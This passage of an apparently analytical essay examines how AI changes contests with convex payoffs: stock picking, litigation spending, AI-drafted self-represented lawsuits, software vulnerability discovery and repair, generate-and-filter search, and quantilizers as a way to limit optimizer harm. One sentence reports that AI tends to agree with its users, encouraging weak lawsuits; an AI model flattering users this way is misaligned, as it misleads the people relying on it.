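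The model was much better at identifying winners than losers. Its lowest-rated stocks did about as well as their risk would predict, and alpha had faded to almost nothing by about the hundredth-ranked stock. The top 10 stocks had an alpha of about 0.18 percent a day, while the top 100 had about 0.12 percent. A quantilizer that picked at random from the highest-rated tenth of the index, favoring larger companies as this portfolio did, would therefore have given up about a third of the alpha, while one that picked from the highest-rated 2 percent would have given up very little.

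These results come from a preliminary draft that covers only nine months. The alpha of the top 20 stocks is 0.184 percent a day in the draft's text but 0.334 percent in its tables. Nobody invested real money, so the results don't show how much money the strategy could absorb. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the alpha, but they base this on the gap between buying and selling prices and leave out how far a large order would move those prices. A $10 billion fund that divided its money equally among 20 stocks would have to put $500 million into each, more than the $365 million traded in the median stock on a typical day, and it would replace more than half of its stocks every day.

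Trials with real money have been small. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with borrowing allowed. Four lost money over about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent. Such a trial can reveal reckless trading, but it is too short to show which model is the better investor. Even if a fund beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and that margin typically varies by 10 points from year to year, it takes about four years of results to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard.

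## Litigation: spending to have the better case

A lawsuit is also a contest for a fixed prize. It differs from the contests described so far because the facts and the law usually favor one side from the start, spending can sway a judge only so far, and the parties can settle.

### Merits as a head start

Katz (1988), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, treats the merits as arguments that one side has before anyone does any work. The plaintiff wins if

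P + M > D + u

where P and D are the numbers of arguments the plaintiff and defendant produce, M is the plaintiff's head start (negative if the merits favor the defendant) and u is luck, including the judge's biases. An extra argument helps only if it changes the verdict, which is most likely in a close case.

In a simple version of the model, where both sides pay the same for legal work, each spends

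V × p × (1 − p)

where V is the amount at stake and p is the plaintiff's chance of winning. With $1 million at stake, each side spends $250,000 if the case is even, $90,000 if one side has a 90 percent chance and $9,900 if it has a 99 percent chance. Since they spend equal amounts, their efforts cancel out and the merits decide how often each wins.

Katz finds that extra spending provokes the other side to spend more, as lawyers often say, only when it comes from the underdog. In the 90 percent case, if the underdog spends an extra $10,000, the favorite's best reply is to add about $4,000. If the favorite spends an extra $10,000, the underdog's best reply is to cut its spending from $90,000 to about $49,000, because its chances have become too poor to justify more.

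Higher legal costs can cancel out the advantage of a stronger case. If a plaintiff with a 91 percent chance of winning on the merits has to pay ten times as much as the defendant for the same legal work, the odds become even. AI could therefore make verdicts fairer if it mainly helps people who can't afford lawyers, and less fair if it mainly helps their opponents.

Spending may also improve a side's chance of winning only up to a limit. In *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, Osório and Luppi (2019) assume that each side can exploit the weak parts of the other's arguments. If 80 percent of the plaintiff's arguments and 70 percent of the defendant's are sound, the plaintiff's chance of winning stays between 30 and 80 percent however much either side spends. With $1 million at stake, each side then spends $125,000, half what it would spend in an evenly matched case without such a limit.

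Most lawsuits settle, because a trial wastes money that the parties could share. In the even case, the plaintiff expects to net $250,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $750,000, so both prefer any settlement between those amounts. But if each side believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff will want at least $550,000 and the defendant will offer at most $450,000. An AI that tells each side what it wants to hear could therefore cause unnecessary trials.

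### Who pays the costs

Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, while under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, working paper 2000, journal version 2005) compares the two rules when neither side starts with an advantage. Each litigant knows what the disputed asset is worth to her but not what it is worth to her opponent. Legal spending improves a case and the better-presented case always wins, so whoever spends more wins.

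Suppose the asset could be worth anything from zero to $1 million to each litigant, with every value equally likely. A litigant who values it at $500,000 spends $125,000 under the American rule and $333,000 under the British. The British rule raises spending because the winner gets her costs back and losing becomes more expensive.

Many systems make the loser repay only part of the winner's costs. If the loser repays a share k, the model implies that

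total spending = (total spending under the American rule)/(1 − k)

In the example, the two litigants together spend an average of $333,000 under the American rule to win an asset worth an average of $667,000 to the winner. If the loser repays half of the winner's costs, they spend an average of $667,000, as much as the asset is worth to the winner on average. As the share repaid approaches 100%, average spending grows without limit.

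People who expect to lose money at trial have a strong reason to avoid it. Baye and colleagues therefore predict fewer but more expensive trials under the British rule, and it is unclear which rule costs society less overall. They also examine an American proposal from 1991 to make the loser reimburse the winner, up to the amount the loser had spent. This would leave average spending unchanged, because litigants who value the asset highly would spend more and the others would spend less.

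These results hold however much a dollar of legal work improves a case, as long as it improves both sides' cases equally. As in Tullock's model, giving both sides the same AI would improve their cases without saving them any money.

The assumption that the better case always wins makes effort as decisive as possible. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, let both effort and the truth affect the verdict:

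odds of winning = F/(1 − F) × (X/Y)^r

F is the defendant's true degree of fault, X and Y are the plaintiff's and defendant's efforts, and r measures how decisive effort is. The table shows what happens when F is one-half and $1 million is at stake.

| r | Chance of winning if one side does twice as much work | Spending by each side, American rule | Spending by each side, British rule | Plaintiff's expected gain, British rule |
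|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | $25,000 | $56,000 | $444,000 |
| 0.25 | 54% | $62,500 | $167,000 | $333,000 |
| 0.5 | 59% | $125,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

If r is above 0.5, a plaintiff with an even case is better off not suing under the British rule. Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, therefore conclude that the case for making losers pay depends heavily on how decisive effort is. Limiting how much the loser repays may work better. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015), in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation*, find that such a limit can reduce the number of suits and possibly the expected spending on them.

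Plenty of cases do go to trial under the British rule, so effort may be less decisive than many models assume, or it may have an upper limit, as Osório and Luppi suggest.

### How much the lawyer matters

Self-represented (pro se) plaintiffs in US federal courts lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Lawyers turn down weak cases, so the figure doesn't show what a lawyer would have achieved. Better evidence comes from courts and legal aid offices that assign lawyers at random.

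In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants got a public defender by rotation, while the others got private lawyers appointed by the court. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19 percent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. Much of the difference may come from resources rather than talent, because the public defenders worked in teams on salaries, while the appointed lawyers received low flat fees and often prepared less. David Abrams and Albert Yoon (2007) found that, within one public defender office in Las Vegas, clients of lawyers with ten years' experience got sentences about 17 percent shorter than clients of first-year lawyers.

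The effect of having a lawyer varies by type of case. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy randomly offered full representation to some tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts and only limited help to the rest. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with one-third of the second. But when Greiner and Pattanayak ran a similar trial with people appealing decisions about unemployment benefits, an offer of representation had no clear effect on who won. Most of these claimants won even without the offer, and the judges did much of the questioning.

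These experiments compare competent help with poor or limited help. Companies with billions at stake choose their own lawyers, so no such experiment has measured how much the best lawyer adds over a very good one.

### AI and self-represented plaintiffs

AI has made it much cheaper to write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding prisoner filings. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, while the number with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level.

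Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Areas that demand sustained expertise, such as patents and product liability, changed little.

The courts' workload grew faster than the number of cases. Each filing, order or scheduled hearing adds an entry to a case's record. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more cases. Entries also rose by 23 percent in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, so the extra work falls on roughly the same number of judges, but so far cases take about as long as before.

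Plaintiffs' results have hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterward. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and clear wins stayed below 1 percent. But there were more cases, so the number of settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and more people probably got something.

To look for AI-written text directly, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial detector. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and underrepresents plaintiffs without lawyers, whose rate may be higher.

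*The New Pro Se* (Or Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that were flagged as likely AI-written with unflagged ones from the same period. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them and 53.6 percent of the others. Among cases that reached a judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of 47 with flagged complaints and 28 of 333 with the others, too small a difference to mean much. AI may not have caused the extra dismissals, since people with weaker cases or less experience may be more likely to use it.

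In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson says that AI removes two filters on lawsuits. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that some people gave up, and a lawyer might have warned others that their case was weak, whereas AI tends to agree with its users. But some of the people it helps have reasonable claims. Nan Zhong, a software manager, sued four universities for racial discrimination after about 80 lawyers and legal organizations declined to take the cases. Zhong used AI to partly defeat a motion to dismiss one of them.

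Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy can't show that AI caused the increase in filings. It points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, that household debt has grown, and that federal agencies have cut back enforcement. It also argues that AI detectors may be unreliable on legal documents. Shah and Levy themselves say they haven't identified a causal effect.

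Debt is a weak explanation for this increase, though. People who fall behind on their debts usually become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cuts in enforcement in 2025 can't explain why the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024. The detector also flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

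In Vermont, the link to AI is easier to see. Self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking the court to order the government to decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one guide recommended drafting the request with Microsoft's free AI and paying a lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont accounts for only a small part of the national increase, but its example makes it likely that cheaper drafting led at least some people to file cases they otherwise wouldn't have.

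### Large stakes and routine disputes

Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $100 in a $10,000 dispute and $10 million in a $1 billion dispute. A company in the larger dispute can therefore justify paying millions for slightly better lawyers or AI, much as the largest firms pay the most for slightly better chief executives. Further improvement is worth less once a side is far ahead, as in other contests, and also as it nears the limit of what arguments can achieve.

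In large cases, AI is most useful for searching the evidence. A litigator told Karp (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, that it can find conflicts among a thousand documents that would take a paralegal or junior lawyer several weeks. Lawyers still decide which arguments to make, and courts set the schedule. Clients in such cases have good reason to pay for a very thorough search, but giving the judge everything it finds can backfire. One law firm told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff it faced who had no lawyer and filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case, although the opposing lawyer thought the plaintiff could have recovered something with a lawyer's help.

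Most disputes are much smaller. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many concern evictions, debts or foreclosures, and many defendants lose by default because they never appear. An AI could make a large difference to a tenant or debtor with a valid defense by filing a correct response on time and explaining what to bring to the hearing. After that, searching for better arguments would rarely add much.

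## Software security: the value of finding the last flaw

One overlooked flaw can be enough to let an attacker into a company's software, even if the defender has fixed all the others. Repairs can therefore become more valuable as fewer flaws remain.

### The arithmetic of the last flaw

Suppose a program has n flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of a breach is

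1 − 0.9^n

If a program has ten flaws, each with an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 65 percent. Repairing the first flaw lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points, while repairing the last lowers it by 10. If a breach would cost $10 million, the first repair is worth about $390,000 and the last is worth $1 million. The value rises because the chances of each flaw not causing a breach multiply, as the chances of success do in O-ring production, where every step must succeed. Once the last flaw is repaired, the payoff curve is flat because there is nothing left to fix.

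The curve is steeper against a better attacker, as the right half of the table shows.

| Flaws left | Chance of breach if the attacker finds each flaw 10% of the time | Reduction from repairing one | Chance of breach if the attacker finds each flaw 50% of the time | Reduction from repairing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 4 points | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 41% | 7 points | 97% | 3 points |
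| 2 | 19% | 9 points | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 10% | 10 points | 50% | 50 points |

Repairing five of the ten flaws does almost nothing to stop the better attacker. So if AI makes attackers better at finding flaws, partial repairs become less useful.

This pattern depends on all flaws being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 40 percent chance of finding one flaw and a 5 percent chance of finding each of the other nine. Repairing the obvious flaw first lowers the chance of a breach from 62 to 37 percent. Each later repair lowers it by at most 5 points. Defenders who can tell which flaws are worst will repair those first, so their early repairs may well be worth the most.

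Good design also makes the last flaw less important. The Firefox browser keeps each website's code in a separate compartment, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take control. If ten flaws are split evenly between two layers and the attacker must get through both, the chance of a breach falls from 65 to 17 percent. The defender should then concentrate repairs on one layer, because fixing all five of its flaws stops the attack, while spreading five repairs across both layers leaves a 5 percent chance of a breach.

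In practice, nobody knows which flaw is the last. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a program that passes 300 hours of automated testing without a problem, and concludes that this is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. That method fails for software, partly because it is hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw. A defender therefore can't tell whether the next repair is worth 4 points or 10, and new code keeps adding flaws.

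### The rising cost of search

The remaining flaws also get harder to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied a common testing method in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. They ran two such tools on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding each additional flaw in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two.

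In one of their hypothetical examples, Google has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five. After Google fixes those, an attacker using the same method would need 250 million machines to find up to five more in a month.

Suppose the first of ten flaws costs $1,000 to find and the cost doubles with each one after that, so the tenth costs $512,000. If a breach would cost $10 million, finding all ten is worthwhile, since the last repair is worth $1 million. If a breach would cost $1 million, the defender should stop after seven, because the last three flaws would cost $896,000 to find and repairing them would be worth only $271,000. From the first flaw to the tenth, the value of a repair rises 2.6-fold while the cost of finding the flaw rises 512-fold, so only defenders with a lot to lose should search for the last one.

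Attackers also have other ways in. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of getting in with a stolen password. Repairing the last flaw then lowers the total chance of a breach from 37 to 30 percent. Cutting the password risk to 10 percent instead would lower the total to 19 percent.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) compares two 2025 reports on how break-ins began. Verizon attributed 20 percent of breaches to software flaws, 22 percent to stolen or misused credentials and 16 percent to phishing (tricking people with fake messages). Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, attributed 33 percent to flaws, 16 percent to stolen credentials and 14 percent to phishing. Many of these flaws were already public, and the victims had not installed the fix. The figures probably miss some of the most sophisticated attacks, because victims don't always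 notice them. Even so, most of these break-ins would still be possible if software were perfect.

### What a flaw is worth

Pesoli and colleagues call the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws "bugonomics". The highest public prices come from brokers who buy zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android phones and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. These prices are for a reliable attack that nobody else has, which usually takes more than one flaw. They have risen as phones and browsers have become harder to break into.

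Software companies pay for flaws too, through rewards called bug bounties. Google paid a record total of more than $17 million in 2025, enough to buy only two or three iPhone attacks at Crowdfense's prices. The comparison is inexact because a bounty pays for a report that lets the company fix the flaw, and doesn't require secrecy or a finished attack.

A flaw's value also changes as people work on it. A candidate report is a suspicion that a flaw exists. A confirmed flaw is one that the software's maintainers accept as real. A shipped fix is a repair that has reached users, and only this makes anyone safer. In the cost model of Pesoli and colleagues, the cost of each confirmed flaw is

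(G + V)/(N × s)

where G is the cost of generating the reports, V is the cost of checking them, N is the number of reports and s is the share that turn out to be real. Preparing, reviewing and releasing the repairs costs extra.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model searched Firefox's code for two weeks in early 2026. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, and 22 of them described real security flaws. Suppose running the model cost $10,000 and an expert paid $200 an hour took an hour to check each report. Each confirmed flaw would then have cost about $1,470. Halving the cost of running the model would save about $230 per flaw, while finding the same 22 flaws with half as many reports would save about $510. The assumed costs are within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues tried, but Anthropic and Mozilla have not published the real ones.

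### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at security work that the company initially offered it only to selected software makers. Pesoli and colleagues describe one search in which a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was less than about $830 for 24 or $420 for 48, before anyone outside the project had checked them. The run that found the most famous flaw, a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, cost less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure.

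Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos found 271 of the security flaws fixed in a single version of Firefox, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, but it fixed 423 in April 2026, with more than 100 people contributing code.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that using AI to find software flaws favors defenders in the long run. When finding a flaw takes an expert many months, an attacker can concentrate on one, but a defender can't afford to look for all of them. When every flaw is cheap to find, the defender can find them first. Mozilla says that the flaws in Firefox are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case new flaws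 might appear as fast as AI finds old ones.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Firefox is an easy case because one organization controls the code and can send updates to its users.

PHP, a programming language behind many websites, is harder to secure because the organizations that run those sites must install the repairs themselves. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) cite an October CNBC report that critical PHP flaws had set off a "global security scramble". CNBC called the episode AI's "Black October".

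### Whether defenders need the best model

If each remaining flaw is worth more than the one before, a model could command a high price by finding just one more flaw than its rivals. Several people have therefore tested whether cheaper models can find the flaws Mythos found.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models the piece of code containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But when Fort showed six models the repaired code three times each, only one recognized the fix every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that calls all code flawed would also have passed the first test, so passing it is weak evidence by itself that a model can tell flawed code from sound code. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that can use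 many different models, so it has a commercial reason to argue that the system matters more than the model.

The other objection is that Fort had told the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no* points out that the models received detailed context about the code. Finding the right few lines among millions is a large part of the work, which is why Pesoli and colleagues argue that rediscovering a known flaw is not a fair measure of discovery. Böhme and Falk's results also show that finding a flaw again is much easier than finding a new one.

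Better evidence comes from flaws that nobody had reported before. Niels Provos, who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, describes his experiments on the blog of the internet registry APNIC. He built a system that lets AI models propose possible flaws in code and then test them. Using models that anyone could buy access to, the system found unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. One of them, found with the Chinese model GLM 5.1, had been there for 18 years. Searching a moderately sized program cost between $30 and $150. However, a smaller model couldn't run the system, and Provos used a stronger model than GLM to work out how serious the 18-year-old flaw was.

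*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open-weight models also cost less on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Aspen Digital, a later open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still performed well below the newest closed models.

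Whether a defender needs the best model therefore depends partly on which models attackers have. Suppose a cheap model can find nine of a program's ten flaws and the best model can find all ten. A defender who uses the cheap model and fixes all nine is safe from attackers with the same model, but not from attackers with the best one. If attackers get an equally good model about six months after the defender does, the defender has those six months to find the tenth flaw. A company that only criminals with cheap tools would attack may never need the best model, while a phone maker whose customers interest foreign governments probably does.

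### Outspending the attacker

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that security is becoming a spending contest, in which a defender has to spend more on finding a program's flaws than attackers will. He bases this on an AISI test in which AI models try to take over a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the models kept making progress as AISI let them use more tokens. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed the test, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, and that the best models still made more progress when given more tokens.

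Breunig put the cost of each Mythos attempt at $12,500. AISI later estimated that an attempt with the same number of tokens cost about $85 with two earlier Claude models, so his figure may be much too high. The test had no defenders, and AISI had built the network with flaws in it. Continued progress on the test doesn't prove that more spending will always turn up more flaws in well-tested software.

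The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, thinks that a model that can't understand a flaw will never find it through repeated runs, because running it on the same code eventually produces the same ideas again. In his view, the side with the better model wins even if the other side has a bigger budget. He says that weak models only appear to find the old OpenBSD flaw because they guess at common kinds of mistakes. Fort disagrees because one cheap model explained that flaw correctly when he gave it the relevant code.

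*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) supports part of Sanfilippo's argument. In its model, a more creative searcher finds more flaws than a less creative one, even if it is slower. The simplest automated testing stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative methods still find new ones after ten years. If that is right, a defender gains little from running an old AI model for longer but should search the same code again whenever a much better one comes out.

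Even if Breunig is right, the defender doesn't have to keep spending forever, because, as he points out, the market value of an attack limits what attackers will pay to find one. In the earlier example, where each flaw costs twice as much to find as the one before, suppose a way in is worth $100,000 to attackers. Once the defender has repaired seven flaws, the eighth costs $128,000 to find, which is more than it's worth to them. If a way in is worth $7 million, as with an iPhone, the defender has to find 13 flaws at a total cost of about $8.2 million. Some risk remains, because an attacker may get lucky and find a flaw cheaply. But the defender has a target based on the attackers' likely gains, and an agent that stops when it reaches that target can do the job.

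Defenders can also share the cost of searching for flaws. If 1,000 companies use the same open-source component and each pays $150, they can fund a $150,000 search, and each repair protects all of them. Breunig notes that popular components also attract more attackers, since a single flaw gives access to many victims.

### Repair becomes the bottleneck

Finding more flaws helps only if someone can repair them. If a team can repair five flaws a week and AI finds twenty, the backlog grows by fifteen every week. A more thorough search would only lengthen the backlog, unless it helped the team choose the five worst flaws to repair.

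Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that so many early AI reports described imaginary flaws that he ended curl's bug bounty in February. The reports then became much better, but they kept coming. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Several people often report the same problem because they use the same tools. Confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix, so curl is mainly short of people who can judge whether a report matters.

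Large companies have had trouble keeping up too. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update for July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws Mythos had found. By November 13, people had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. But Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, thinks the surge in repairs prompted by AI may have peaked.

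*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic gets credit for only 442 of the year's public entries. This understates its share of the flaws, because one entry can cover many. Mozilla put 316 flaws, most found by Mythos, into three entries. Cornelißen also reports that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of disclosed flaws. If that share holds while disclosures double, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, but the great majority never lead to an attack.

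Rushing every repair can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose a hurried repair has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million outage, for an expected cost of $10,000. If a breach would cost $500,000 and the chance of an attack through a typical flaw is at most 1.4 percent, the repair is worth at most $7,000. A company should test it first and save emergency repairs for flaws that attackers are likely to use. Hendrix and Faler suggest that hasty repairs contributed to a series of outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

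Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging AI security work by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, rather than by the number of reports. They want companies that depend on open-source software to check the AI's findings themselves and send maintainers a tested repair with each report. For some flaws, Mozilla's experience suggests that changing the software's design to block a whole category of attack takes even less work than repairing the flaws one at a time. Its engineers once made such a change to Firefox, and when they read the records of the AI's searches, they saw that the AI had repeatedly tried that kind of attack without success.

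## Generating many candidates and filtering them

People who use AI to look for software flaws often run a model hundreds of times and keep only the findings that pass a check. The same method, generate-and-filter, has produced faster algorithms, better chips and new theorems. If it works in enough domains, buyers with convex payoffs could get extreme results without using a maximizing agent.

### How selection adds up

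A generator, usually a language model, produces candidates on a fixed budget. A test scores them, and the system keeps the best ones. In many systems, the generator then modifies these, and the cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

Repeating the cycle of generating and filtering can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a better algorithm requires five improvements, each building on the one before, and a model finds the next improvement once in 100 attempts. Finding all five in a single attempt would take about 10 billion tries on average. If the test can detect each improvement and the system keeps it, the average falls to about 500.

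Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in January 2024, worked this way. A language model repeatedly rewrote short programs, and a computer scored the solution each program produced. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496.

Many attempts help even without the repetition. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each, and 56 percent at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt.

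That is an average gain of about 5 percentage points for each doubling of the number of attempts, so later attempts add much less than early ones. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, five attempts would have solved 58 percent. The model needed far more because it almost never solved some of the problems. Reaching 56 percent also requires a test that recognizes a correct repair. Without one, picking one of the 250 attempts at random would solve 15.9 percent on average, the same as making a single attempt.

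AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, can improve much longer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a test. A language model then changes some of the better programs in the current pool (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool, and the system also preserves some variety so that it doesn't pursue a single approach (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has helped design the company's next AI chips and solve open problems in mathematics.

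The generator may not have to be the best model available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and its experiments include open-weight models. Writing the test that filters the candidates can be harder than finding a capable generator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions.

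### The Navier–Stokes search

In September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

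OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry rewards of $1 million each. It set agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. The staff also shared each group's most useful ideas with the other groups.

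A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof of a Millennium Prize problem 88 hours after the search began. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. That is more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim.

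People had already narrowed the search. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into a single flow with a singularity. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the main remaining problem was to make that force smooth.

The credit is in dispute. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced solutions to closely related problems, which they had worked on for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster saying he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their sessions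 helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the broader worry about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

Willison also suggests that a rumor of an unpublished solution may now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars trying to get there first. If so, cheap generation intensifies races to be first, even when finishing a week earlier has little scientific value.

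The Navier–Stokes search is good evidence that agents can achieve an extreme result with limited means and a clear stopping point. The agents worked in isolation and under monitoring, with a stored copy of the internet. People chose the problems and moved the agents between them, and a checked proof gave the search a natural end.

The Navier–Stokes result is much weaker evidence that modest agents would have been enough. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million each, which is about as much text as a hundred novels. Each agent may have searched very hard within its own task. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they were more like a huge research team than 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the result with what a single agent or a group of weaker ones could have done. Another OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry,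 and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built to search through proof strategies.

### What a quantilizer gives up

A quantilizer draws at random from the best fraction q of a trusted source's options, which limits harm more precisely than a fixed budget does. Taylor proved in her 2016 paper that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's, because it never picks any option more than 1/q times as often as the source would. If one in a million of a human trader's plans would crash a market, a quantilizer that draws from the best 1 percent of them would pick such a plan at most once in 10,000 times.

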